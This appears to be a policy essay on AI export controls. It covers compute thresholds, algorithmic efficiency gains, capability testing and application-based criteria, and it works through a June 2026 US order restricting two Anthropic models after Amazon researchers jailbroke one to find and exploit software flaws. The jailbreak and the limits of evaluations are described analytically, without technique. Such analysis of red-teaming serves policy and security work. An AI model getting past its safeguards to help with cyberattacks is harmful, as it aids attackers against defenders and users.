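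That advice is now outdated. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text after pretraining. Their capability scores were 127 and 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. According to Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, GPT-5 needed less training compute than the earlier GPT-4.5 because OpenAI concentrated on the later training of a smaller model. Epoch AI's low-precision estimate for GPT-4.5 was 6.4 × 10^25 operations. If that estimate is right, GPT-5, OpenAI's new flagship, was below California's threshold. Both California and EU law do count the compute used in later training.

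A count of training operations leaves out the computing that a model uses to answer a question. Reasoning models such as o3 work through a problem at length before they reply, so the same weights give better answers to a user who pays for more computing. This weakens the link between training compute and ability, which is why Epoch AI declined to estimate the training compute of o1 and o3 from their scores. A rule could in principle convert one kind of computing into the other, but *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* cautions that the conversion rate may differ from task to task.

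Distillation transfers ability from a large model to a small one. The developer collects answers from the large model, called the teacher, and trains the small one to reproduce them. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, an early distilled model, DistilBERT, kept 97 percent of its teacher's capabilities with 40 percent fewer parameters and about 3 percent of the training compute. Under the EU's law, the count of training compute should include compute spent on generating artificial training data, which would cover the teacher's answers. The law doesn't mention the compute used to train the teacher, which is usually far greater.

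The problem is worse for export controls because the teacher model may belong to someone else. According to the Harvard Law Review, Anthropic has frequently warned that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek extracted capabilities from its models by systematically questioning them. Requiring a licence to export a large model's weights wouldn't stop this, since the rival needs only the model's answers.

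Compute thresholds miss specialised models altogether. Epoch AI looked for models above 10^25 FLOP in biology, audio generation and game-playing and found none. Sastry and colleagues, who favour governing AI through compute, concede that small models for military use need some other approach. The target detectors in the European military test are models of this kind, and a threshold high enough to exempt hospitals would also exempt the detectors. The executive order set a lower threshold for biological models, but it had to describe their training data to do so, and other fields would need their own descriptions.

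### Two years of efficiency gains

Better methods and data reduce the compute that developers need for a given capability. If the requirement falls by a factor of g each year, a capability that takes C operations today will take C/gᵗ after t years. Estimates of g differ widely.

Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* gives a low estimate of about 1.6× a year, with data and model size held constant. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, from February 2026, lists three estimates of 3× to 4×, one of them from Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. That same month, Anson Ho of Epoch AI gave a best guess of 10× across all stages of training, with an 80 percent range of 2× to 50×. The highest figures are for catching up with a capability that others have already reached. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a forecast of about 20×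 over the next year, with an 80 percent range of 2× to 200×.

Suppose each rate holds for two years, and take a capability that needs 10^26 FLOP at the start.

| Source of the rate | Gain per year | Gain in two years | FLOP needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 | 2.6 | 3.9 × 10^25 |
| Low end of the middle group | 3 | 9 | 1.1 × 10^25 |
| Epoch AI | 10 | 100 | 10^24 |
| MIRI | 20 | 400 | 2.5 × 10^23 |

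The EU's threshold is ten times lower than California's. If the computing power needed for a given ability falls threefold each year, a model that California's law only just covers today would have an equally capable successor in two years that is barely above the EU's threshold. If it falls tenfold each year, the successor would be well below both thresholds. A rival is by definition catching up, so a security control probably has to account for the higher rates.

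The table uses a single value for g, but g almost certainly varies. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) started from an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. At small scale, they could account for less than a 100-fold gain. Most of the rest depended on scale. Two changes supplied 88 percent of the gain they reconstructed, measured in logarithms: the move to transformers from LSTMs, an older design that reads text one token at a time, and a better balance between model size and the amount of text. Both save a larger share of the computing in a large run than in a small one, so a rival with few chips would benefit less than the table suggests. But Ho points out that the experiments stopped at about 10^18 FLOP, while the conclusions extend to 10^23, a very long extrapolation.

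Better data seems to have improved training efficiency more than better methods have. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, combined the public training recipes and data sets of each year from 2019 to 2025. At 10^19 FLOP, data made training 12 times more efficient, and changes to the model made it 3.7 times more efficient. If the two gains multiply, efficiency rose about 44 times in six years, or 1.9 times a year. This may explain why Gundlach's figure, which holds the data fixed, is so low. A rule against sharing methods would therefore not restrict the larger source of efficiency gains.

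These estimates rest mostly on models from before 2026. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra and Denain (2026) analysed figures that OpenAI released in November and found that its loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the three years before. A company can also reduce loss by using more computing, so a faster fall doesn't by itself show a gain in efficiency. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, attributes the jump to two years of delayed research and delayed growth in training runs arriving together. If that is right, the underlying rate of progress may have changed little.

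### Falling prices are a separate cause

Cheaper AI and AI that needs less computing affect a threshold in opposite ways, though people often confuse the two. *The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of running a model at a given level of benchmark performance has fallen by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. After allowing for the part of that decline due to competition and better chips, it attributes a factor of about 3 a year to more efficient algorithms, which is in the middle group of estimates above. Using the full price decline in the drift calculation would give a 25- to 100-fold gain over two years instead of a 9-fold gain.

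Cheaper chips lower the price of a training run but not its FLOP count. Heim and Koessler cite a finding that the number of operations per dollar on AI chips doubles every 2.1 years. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 FLOP that costs $70 million today would cost about $36 million in two years. More companies could then afford to cross the threshold, and the rule would cover more of them.

A fixed threshold can become over-inclusive and under-inclusive at once, as LawAI predicted. It covers a growing number of ordinary commercial models, while efficiency gains let small models fall below it even though they can do what the models it originally targeted did.

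The second effect is already visible in what people can run at home. Epoch AI's *Top 10 data insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* reports that the best open models that fit on a consumer graphics card trail the most advanced models by a year or less. These models are small once finished, but some may have taken a lot of computing to train. Still, if a government had controlled a model's weights because of what the model could do, a freely downloadable model would often have had the same ability within about a year.

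### The computer-speed limits of the 1990s

The United States has tried to control computing with numerical thresholds before. During the 1990s exporters needed a licence for any computer above a certain speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). From 1996 the limit depended on the destination. The table gives the limit for civilian buyers in a group of countries that included China, Russia and India. From August 2000 the same limit applied to military buyers in those countries.

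| Date of announcement | Limit in MTOPS |
|---|---|
| October 1995 | 7,000 |
| July 1999 | 12,300 |
| February 2000 | 20,000 |
| August 2000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 |
| January 2002 | 190,000 |

The limit rose 27-fold in a little over six years, with most of the increase in the last two. Ordinary computers kept reaching it. In 1999 Apple advertised a desktop computer, the Power Mac G4, as so fast that the government classed it as a weapon. Buyers could also link cheap computers into a cluster faster than any machine the rule forbade. In December 2000 the General Accounting Office, which audits the government for Congress, called the system ineffective. The government changed how it measured computer performance in 2006.

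Officials raised the threshold because they couldn't control machines that anyone could buy, even though weapons designers could still use them. American laboratories had designed much of the country's nuclear arsenal on computers far slower than 7,000 MTOPS. Each revision kept the list of controlled computers short by removing another class of machine.

Unlike a speed limit, a FLOP threshold counts the whole training run, so a developer can't avoid it by linking many slow chips, provided that someone adds up the operations. But speed limits went out of date mainly because hardware improved, and a FLOP threshold can go out of date faster because AI methods and data improve too.

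### Which way to move the line

Regulators can update a threshold, but Heim and Koessler acknowledge that it isn't obvious whether to raise or lower it. More efficient training is a reason to lower it, while the growing number of harmless models above it, run by smaller and smaller companies, is a reason to raise it.

How a compute threshold should change over time depends on the control's purpose. If a government wants to keep a particular dangerous ability from a rival, the threshold must fall as fast as the compute needed for that ability. If it wants to keep its lead, the threshold should rise with the largest training runs. Kumar and Manning find that thresholds set relative to the largest run cover a fairly stable number of models each year, which makes them much easier to administer.

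A single threshold can't serve both aims for long. The largest runs have grown about fourfold a year, so a relative threshold would rise 16-fold in two years. Over the same period, a threshold for a fixed ability would have to fall 9-fold if efficiency improved threefold a year, or 100-fold if it improved tenfold a year. Two thresholds that started equal would end up 144 or 1,600 times apart.

Measuring the result of training would avoid some of these problems. Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, proposes that AI developers compare models by their pretraining loss and base shared safety standards on it. Pachocki, who is OpenAI's chief scientist, aims to pace AI development, not to control exports. For either purpose, a threshold based on loss would still cover a model that reached it with a tenth of the computing power, so more efficient pretraining would no longer exempt a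 model.

In the reply *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan (2026), calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning, so GPT-4o and o3 would look alike. Lorica, citing the same reply, adds that a limit on pretraining would push laboratories to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems. Loss also depends on the text used to measure it. OpenAI measured it on its own computer code, which a foreign developer doesn't have and OpenAI would be unwise to share. Access is the harder problem for a security control. A government can estimate a rival's computing power from its chips and electricity use, but it needs access to the rival's model to measure loss or test capabilities directly.

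### An idea has no FLOP count

Even a threshold that stayed at the right level would cover only models, so it would not apply to the paper on faster training. Suppose the paper's method cuts the computing needed for a given capability to a third. A developer who had planned a training run of 2 × 10^26 operations could then reach the same result with about 6.7 × 10^25, which is below California's threshold and the former US federal ones. Once the paper is published, developers could therefore train a model this capable without crossing a threshold that would previously have applied.

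A drafter might try to set a threshold for the paper itself. It could be based on the computing used in the paper's experiments, but Barnett found that many of the methods in leading models needed very little. It could also be based on the computing that the method saves, which is how the draft treaty on superintelligence would identify restricted research.

Gundlach and colleagues show why that number is hard to determine. In their experiments, the transformer needed 7.9 times less computing than an LSTM to reach a modest level of loss and 29 times less to reach a better one. Extrapolated to the largest runs of 2017, the saving was about 77-fold. An official who tested the method only on a small network would have underestimated its value in large ones. The savings from individual changes also can't simply be multiplied together. Doing so for the changes the researchers tested gave a factor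 of 21.7, but the changes together delivered only 7.9. The value of any one method depends on what else the developer already uses, which a reviewer looking at a draft is unlikely to know.

Thresholds may even make research into more efficient training more attractive. A company just above the line can avoid the rule by training more efficiently, so a method that saves computing can also save the cost of compliance. Lorica reports a related worry at Anthropic, that laboratories held back by a limit on pretraining would use the time to find better ways to train. Those methods would be ready when the limit rose, and if a threshold were the only control, their inventors could send them to anyone in the meantime.

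## Thresholds of tested capability

Training compute is only a proxy for capability, so a government could instead test what a finished model can do. A threshold of tested capability restricts a model once tests show that it is too good at a particular harmful task, such as giving serious help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon. The rule's drafters have to specify the task, the level of performance that triggers the restriction, and the test conditions, including how long the model may work and which tools it may use.

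Tests of hacking ability can be fairly direct. Testers give a model programs with known flaws and count how many it can find or exploit. Nobody can safely run the equivalent test for biological weapons, so testers need substitutes. They might ask two groups of people to plan a harmless laboratory procedure of similar difficulty, one group with the model and the other with a search engine. If 40 percent of the first group succeed and 25 percent of the second, the improvement from using the model, called uplift, is 15 percentage points.

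AI companies set capability thresholds for themselves. Anthropic's safety policy has one for progress that AI accelerates, and it applies whether the company observes the acceleration or only expects it. The company can therefore meet the threshold based on a forecast, before any test shows that it has.

The United States had no published export rule of this kind in June 2026, when the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models because officials feared what the models could do.

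### The order of 12 June 2026

On 9 June Anthropic released one model as two products. Fable 5, for the general public, had strong safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to a small group of partners for defensive security work. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people.

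Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, found a jailbreak, a way past Fable's safeguards. They got the model to identify several software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on 11 June. The White House asked the National Security Agency to help review it. According to *Anthropic Is Still at Odds With the White House Over Claude Fable* (2026), the agency replied that it believed users could remove the safeguards.

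Officials spent hours the next day urging Anthropic to withdraw Fable. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites a company source who says the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down and provided no details of the threat. Late that afternoon, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent the company a letter. News Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026) quotes its central clause, which required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model "to any destination worldwide" or to any foreign person anywhere. Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties if the company disobeyed.

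Under the export rules, a foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a permanent resident, or any organisation incorporated outside the United States. The order therefore covered foreign users inside the United States and some of Anthropic's own researchers. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. By about ten that evening, American customers had lost access too, although the order did not mention them.

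### The government's reasons and the company's reply

Lutnick's stated reason was an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in China, Russia or other countries of concern would use the models or obtain them through others (Freifeld, 2026, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*). David Sacks, a presidential adviser, gave a fuller public account, which Fortune (2026) summarises. He wrote that a credible partner of both sides had found the jailbreak, that officials had asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix it or withdraw the model, and that the administration had reluctantly imposed the control after Amodei refused. Another official told Axios that Anthropic had known a jailbreak was possible and released the model anyway.

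There may have been another reason. In *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent*, Hoefer (2026) mentions a report that a group linked to China had gained access to Mythos. The report rests on a single source, and Anthropic denies that officials ever raised the matter.

Given the facts as the government saw them, acting quickly was reasonable. Officials had a report from a company with a stake in Anthropic's success and a supporting opinion from their own specialists. The model was already available to the public, and its maker had warned that its underlying abilities were exceptional. If a hostile intelligence service had learned the bypass, withdrawing the model a month later would not have undone any attacks already carried out.

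Anthropic disputed the facts in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), maintaining that the demonstration it had reviewed turned up only a few minor, previously known flaws that other public models could find without any bypass. The government had given the company only verbal evidence. Before the release, American and British government testers and private testers had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards without finding a universal jailbreak, one that unlocks a wide range of harmful abilities. The company also said that the government approved the release.

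Anthropic argued that no developer can currently make a model fully resistant to jailbreaks, so a rule that any narrow jailbreak justifies a recall would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. The company accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, provided that a statute sets out a fair and transparent process based on technical facts.

Two weeks of testing by Anthropic showed that what Amazon obtained was ordinary, as the company had argued. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same flaws, and every model Anthropic tested, at least eight in all, reproduced the demonstration of how to exploit one. These are the company's own tests, but CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also describes the abilities in Amazon's report as well short of cutting-edge.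 The tests don't rule out that a better bypass could have reached the abilities that set Mythos apart, which may have been what officials feared.

Many security experts sided with the company. Alex Stamos, Facebook's former security chief, led an open letter asking the government to lift the order. More than 80 people signed it on 14 June, and SC Media soon counted 126 signatures. The signatories called models of this class "quite good" but "not uniquely good" at finding and exploiting flaws, and warned that the order took a tool away from defenders while Chinese open models were only months behind. But Zack Korman, co-founder of an AI security company, found the letter's statements contradictory. Davi Ottenheimer, a security specialist who also opposed the order, accused some signatories of playing down abilities they had earlier presented as a threat.

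### Is access to a hosted model an export?

Lutnick cited two legal provisions. Section 744.22 of the export regulations concerns military-intelligence uses by users from a specified group of countries, and section 4817(b)(1) of title 50 of the US Code allows interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security. The Harvard Law Review finds section 744.22 an odd choice for an order that applied to every foreigner, and notes that Lutnick did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models made possible. "Is informed" letters are fairly routine, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

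Neither provision settles what Anthropic exports when someone abroad asks its model a question and gets an answer. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers three possibilities: the model's weights, its outputs, and access to the running model.

The weights fit export law best, because they are the technology itself. But they stay on Anthropic's servers, so a control on them would affect the company's foreign employees, including some it might need to repair the safeguards, but not ordinary users.

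A model's outputs could legally count as technology, for example if an answer helped someone build a controlled hacking tool. The Harvard Law Review objects that Lutnick's letter named no particular outputs or controlled items and restricted the entire models, including answers they had not yet produced.

The last issue is access, where the law is weakest. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code, and a user of Fable sees neither the weights nor the code. In 2016 the Bureau of Industry and Security explained that potential access to technology is not a release, and it has treated cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. The government could argue that access ultimately amounts to release because it makes distillation possible. But the Harvard Law Review points out that the deemed-export rule excludes object code, even though an engineer can laboriously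 reconstruct source code from it.

The House of Representatives has also acted as if existing law does not cover remote access. In January 2026 it passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use controlled American technology remotely.

On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a company that had built its product on Fable, sued the government in Washington. It argued that the order exceeded the export-control statute, the emergency-powers statute and the law on how agencies make decisions, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). It also invoked the major questions doctrine, which requires an agency to have clear authority from Congress for decisions of great economic and political importance. Legion dropped the suit after access returned, as its lawyers report in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis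 Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), so no judge ruled on its arguments.

How much a capability threshold can do under existing export law depends on whether the law covers only a model's weights or also access to the model. If it covers only the weights, a foreign government agency may lawfully use a dangerous capability through an ordinary account unless another rule prohibits it. If it also covers access, a licence requirement can stop that agency, but the requirement also applies to foreign students, hospitals and programmers who use the same model for other purposes.

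### How the restrictions ended

The government relaxed the order in two steps. On 26 June it let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to a list of approved organisations, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign staff. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) puts the list at more than 100 American companies and federal agencies. The controls on Fable stayed in place, and Lutnick reserved the right to change the list at any time, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

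On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models, and Fable returned the next day. *US lifts curbs on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman, 2026) lists the terms. Anthropic agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. The department may require a licence again if circumstances change or the company breaks its commitments. In its announcement, Anthropic also promised to give government testers early access to models that significantly advance abilities relevant to national security.

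The company had meanwhile trained a new classifier, a small AI system that blocks dangerous requests and answers. It stops the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* quotes Lutnick citing an evaluation of the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, but adds it was unclear which changes had persuaded officials.

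This makes it hard to reconstruct any threshold behind the order. Anthropic reports that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing office, examined both the old and the new safeguards and considered them extraordinarily strong. If so, a model that the government's own testers thought well protected needed a licence on 12 June but not on 30 June, though its underlying abilities had presumably not changed. Officials may have had a consistent standard, but they never published one, so other developers couldn't tell how close their models were to it. OpenAI, for instance, limited GPT-5.6 to vetted partners that month at the government's request, without any export order.

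### One skill for defence and attack

Defenders and attackers both have to find a flaw in a program before they can fix or exploit it. Attackers also have to trigger it, and defenders often do too, to prove that it is real. Their work differs only afterwards, when the defender writes a patch and the attacker builds a tool for breaking into other people's machines. A test that counts the flaws a model finds therefore measures an ability that both need.

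A capability can be as general as a method. Gradient descent trains networks for both hospitals and armies, and skill at finding security flaws helps both banks and the thieves who target them. Premise 1 of the argument, about shared methods, therefore also has a counterpart for capabilities, so controlling capabilities instead of methods does not by itself separate sensitive work from harmless work.

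Legitimate and harmful uses overlap less at the later steps of an attack. Anthropic's scheme for its classifiers treats a request to look for vulnerabilities as ambiguous, but a request to build a chain of exploits as clearly harmful. Testing whether a model can carry out a whole attack on a defended network would probably identify dangerous models better than testing whether it can find flaws. It would still flag models that penetration testers want, since these testers are paid to carry out whole attacks.

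Even inside the product, the two purposes are hard to separate. Anthropic set Fable's classifiers to block many requests that it knew were probably harmless, so that they would miss fewer harmful ones. In the terms of the sorting problem, it accepted a higher f to get a higher r. The classifier that helped to end the dispute goes further in that direction and flags more routine coding and debugging than before.

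Cryptography provided a clearer case in July 2026. HAWK was a candidate for an American standard for digital signatures, which prove who sent a message. Its designers meant it to withstand quantum computers, and it had survived two years of expert review. Then one researcher and Claude Mythos Preview, an earlier Anthropic model, found an attack that halved its effective key strength, according to Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). The model worked for 60 hours, at a usage cost of about $100,000. HAWK's designers withdrew it a day after the result appeared, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026).

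Breaking a scheme with a strength of n bits takes about 2^n steps, so halving the strength reduces that to about 2^(n/2). Halving a strength of 128 bits, for example, cuts the work from about 2^128 steps to 2^64, a factor of about 18 billion billion.

The attack hurt no one because nobody had deployed HAWK, and it kept a weak scheme from becoming a standard. A hostile intelligence service that found the attack first could have kept it secret until governments adopted HAWK, then used the attack to help forge signatures. The model, its skill and the mathematics would have been the same in both cases. A capability test would have correctly flagged Mythos Preview as dangerous, but a control based on that test would also have kept the model from foreign cryptographers who help to check such standards.

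### When a comparable model is already available

Anthropic's main defence was that other models could do the same thing. Hoefer distinguishes a rule that restricts any model with a sensitive ability from one that restricts a model only if it adds materially to what an adversary can already do. The defence matters only if the government is applying the second rule.

Let s be a model's score on a test of hacking ability, and b the score of the best model that an adversary can already get. The first rule restricts the model if

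s ≥ T

and the second if

s − b ≥ Δ

where T and Δ are levels that the regulator chooses. Suppose T is 50 points and Δ is 10. A new model scores 62, and a freely downloadable one scores 58. The first rule restricts the new model, and the second leaves it alone because it adds only 4 points.

The second rule avoids controls that make domestic companies lose customers while denying an adversary almost nothing. But a regulator who applies it must know what every other model can do, including unpublished foreign ones. The signatories of the open letter thought it likely that the Chinese government has private capabilities beyond those of the published models. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that CAISI, the natural office to make the comparison, has roughly 30 staff and has received about $30 million since 2024. Hoefer suspects that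 agencies will gradually come to favor the first rule simply because it is easier to administer.

The second rule also has a loophole. If earlier American models count as available, companies could release eight models in a row, each 5 points better than the last. An adversary with access to all of them would gain 40 points, though no single release would reach the 10-point limit. In a related argument for the first rule, Hoefer says a government can't take back a capability that has already spread, so waiting for proof that a model adds something new may mean acting too late.

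Anthropic's proposed scale for jailbreak severity mostly follows the second rule. It would score how far a jailbreak takes the user beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it opens up, how much effort an attack then needs, and how easily others could learn the technique. The Amazon finding would score low on the first criterion if the company's tests are right. The HAWK attack, though not a jailbreak, would score high on the same criterion because two years of human review had missed the weakness. The scale would let officials debate how severe a jailbreak is as well as whether one exists, although the companies drafting it would benefit from a lenient one.

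Matching results on one task are weak evidence that two models are equally dangerous. A cheap model and an excellent one may both find a flaw that is easy to find. To compare them, testers need tasks that at least one of them fails.

### What a test can miss

A model that fails a test may still have the ability. Suppose that it succeeds at a difficult attack with probability p on each independent attempt. Its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is

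1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If p, the chance that a single attempt succeeds, is 1 percent, testers who allow 10 attempts have about a 10 percent chance of seeing a success. An attacker who makes 500 attempts has a more than 99 percent chance. Attackers can often make that many attempts because they can check automatically whether an exploit works and discard the failures. A model's failure in testing therefore sets an upper limit on its ability only at roughly the testers' level of effort.

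Testers who gave Mythos Preview only an afternoon and a few hundred dollars would very likely have concluded that it could not break the HAWK scheme. To avoid such mistakes, testers would need a budget close to that of a well-funded adversary for every ability on the list. Better tools and further training can also improve a model after its test, as Heim and Koessler noted about compute thresholds, so tests have to be repeated.

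Testers must also decide whether to test the model with its safeguards. Fable and Mythos share the same underlying model, so a test without safeguards would treat them alike. That is the right test for a control on weights, because classifiers are separate systems and anyone who has the weights can run the model without them. For a control on access, the safeguards matter a great deal, and the result depends on the best jailbreak found so far. Much of the June dispute was about this second kind of test. The officials had one example of a bypass, and the company had thousands of hours of mostly failed attempts.

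### Results arrive after the research

Developers have to train a model before anyone can test it. By then the researchers have chosen the architecture, worked out the training method and perhaps told colleagues abroad about both. A capability threshold can keep the finished weights in the country, but it can't take back the knowledge used to produce them. The June order came even later, three days after the public release and after testing in which the government had taken part.

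The order had the same weakness in how it treated foreign staff. It barred Anthropic's foreign researchers from using the models, although some of these researchers may have helped build them and would still know how to do so.

Regulators could restrict a project because they expect its model to cross the threshold, as Anthropic's policy does for accelerated progress. The control would then apply earlier, but it would depend on a forecast instead of a test, and an exporter would find a forecast much harder to check or contest. Neither approach would cover the paper on faster training, because it contains no model to test and its method could raise the score of every model trained with it, including models that nobody has planned yet.

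### Where tests do better than technique or size

For finished models, a good capability test still improves on thresholds based on architecture or training compute. The test applies to any architecture, so a developer can't escape the control by switching away from transformers. It also applies regardless of how much compute went into the model, so the control would cover a small distilled model that can plan a serious cyberattack but not an enormous one that is good only at weather forecasting. Efficiency gains weaken a compute threshold every year but don't weaken a test of a fixed ability, though the tasks may need replacing once models have seen the answers.

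A threshold based on tests also gives developers a way to comply. A company can add safeguards to a hosted model and have it tested again, but it can't reduce the number of operations already used to train the model. Something like this happened in June, though no published standard defined when the safeguards were good enough.

The response to a test can depend on how serious the result is. Rasser proposes that a narrow jailbreak should lead to a repair and monitoring, and moderate help with misuse to narrower access and better records. Temporary restrictions would follow only if users could bypass the safeguards on a high-risk ability, and an emergency order only if there were an acute threat. He would require independent validation and a written finding for any lasting restriction. CAISI has already carried out more than 40 evaluations, so some of the expertise exists. But CAISI lacks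 the published standard that Hoefer calls for, which would link particular findings to particular restrictions.

Officials could use such a standard to identify which models are powerful enough to worry about, but not which users are defenders. For that, the government relied on the approach of 26 June, when it kept the control on Mythos 5 and listed the organisations that could have it.

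## Criteria based on application

The government approved organisations for Mythos 5 based on who they were and what they did, since the model was the same for everyone. An application-based criterion turns that kind of judgement into a general rule about what a system is for, regardless of the method it uses. Under such a rule, a company could export an image detector for counting cars but would need a licence to export the same detector for use in a missile.

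Basing criteria on application means dropping premise 2 of the argument, which limited a rule to features of the method. Officials then have to establish what a piece of software is for, which can mean at least three different things.

### Design, adaptation and end use

The design purpose of the drone system that finds people on the ground is mountain rescue, if that is what its developers built it for. Its adaptation is what its training data, labels and attached hardware equip it to do, which is to spot people from above. Its end use is what a particular recipient does with it. An army, for example, might use it to find enemy soldiers.

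| Version of the criterion | Where an official finds the evidence | How the answer can change |
|---|---|---|
| Design purpose | Plans, contracts, grant applications, marketing | Developers can describe the purpose more vaguely |
| Adaptation | Training data, labels, fine-tuned weights, sensors and controls | Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune them again |
| End use | Orders, the recipient's identity, conduct after delivery | The recipient can change its mind at any time |

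Existing law uses all three versions of the criterion. The "specially designed" test depends mainly on how a product was developed, and a catch-all control depends on the end use. No general legal test depends on adaptation alone, but adaptation can serve as evidence for the other two, and an official can examine it in the software itself. A rule written in terms of one version can also end up working as another when companies try to apply it.

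### Data and integration as evidence of purpose

In SIPRI's 2026 analysis, Kolja Brockmann examines the stages of an AI system's development to find where its purpose becomes visible. Developers set a goal, prepare the data, choose a learning method and train the model. Someone then builds the model into a larger system.

The learning method is the least useful indicator of a model's application. Brockmann argues that basic algorithms have so many applications that they usually fail the "required" test, even when the finished model is controlled. Gradient descent, for example, can train one network to recognise tanks and another to recognise tumours.

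The data are more revealing because developers choose and label examples with a goal in mind. A data set with boxes around "vehicles" could belong to a road-safety project, but one that distinguishes a T-72 from other tanks probably belongs to an army or its supplier.

Brockmann makes an exception for methods that learn from large amounts of unlabelled data. This exception is important because language models learn this way during pretraining. Their purpose may not be clear from their data until someone fine-tunes them.

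Integration is further evidence of how a model is likely to be used, since a detector wired to a munition's steering has far fewer possible uses than one on a laptop. Brockmann suggests that integration can also show whether a model enables tasks with a high potential for misuse, such as violations of human rights or the laws of war.

He makes four proposals. Governments could state which end uses of AI trigger controls and apply particularly strict controls to some, such as integration into fully autonomous weapons. They could publish guidance on when data and models count as "required" or "specially designed". They could add specific sensitive systems, such as face recognition, to control lists, with technical parameters that make data and models easier to classify. They could also extend military end-use controls to more high-risk destinations and users.

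The proposed list entries concern what a product is, while the end-use rules concern how it is later used, so a government could adopt either without the other. Both depend on agreement about which uses are unacceptable. Treaties provide that agreement for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but Brockmann finds no agreed list of conventional military AI uses that deserve special restriction. Two licensing officers could therefore agree on how an army will use a target-selection model and still disagree about whether to allow the export.

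Brockmann concedes that none of this would let export controls cover every off-the-shelf model without serious disruption, even though some may end up in military systems.

### The British definition of 2021

The United Kingdom has tried an application-based definition in law, though for company takeovers rather than exports. A buyer who takes control of an AI company may gain its models, its data and the knowledge of its staff, so a government that screens takeovers faces much the same problem of definition. Under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, buyers, whether British or foreign, must notify the government and wait for clearance before taking control of certain companies in 17 sensitive sectors.

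The UK Government's first draft defined AI by "cognitive functions" and "complex tasks". Most of those who commented on the definition found it unclear and too broad, according to the government's *National Security and Investment* (2021). Many objected that the risk depends on how sensitive the outcome is and has little to do with how complex the task is. Several wanted to remove AI from the list of sectors because it is an underlying technology, and they expected the other sectors, such as defence, to cover any dangerous uses.

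The government replied that the other sectors would miss some risks from AI. But it accepted that the definition was too broad, and limited it to three applications that it considered riskier than the rest. The final text, in the UK Government's *The National Security and Investment Act 2021 (Notifiable Acquisition)* (2021), still begins with a very general description. AI is technology for programming or training a device or software to perceive its environment through data, interpret data in a way that approximates cognitive abilities, and make recommendations, predictions or decisions, all with a specific objective in view. A company falls within the sector only if it does research into AI, or develops or produces things that use AI, for one of these purposes:

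- "the identification or tracking of objects, people or events"
- advanced robotics
- cyber security

Because this wording doesn't name any technique, it still applied when developers moved from convolutional networks to transformers. It also covers research directly. A company that studied faster training in order to track vehicles would be in the sector, but one that studied it to translate novels would not. A company that studied it with no particular application in mind would probably be outside the sector, even though its results would also help with tracking.

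Clifford Chance's *Narrower definitions for mandatory notifications* (2021) pointed out as soon as the three applications appeared that the definition was still broad. Identifying objects is a large part of what computer vision does, from sorting fruit to reading number plates. Including "events" broadens the definition further, since a program that flags unusual card payments arguably identifies events. Hospitals and intelligence agencies both need these functions, so choosing such general applications instead of methods does little to separate them.

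Ministers can call in a takeover outside the three applications for review, whether or not anyone has notified them of it. They could therefore narrow the duty to notify and still have the power to stop a deal they had not foreseen. An exporter's government has no equivalent power once a rival has copied a model.

### From purpose to capability, and a new draft

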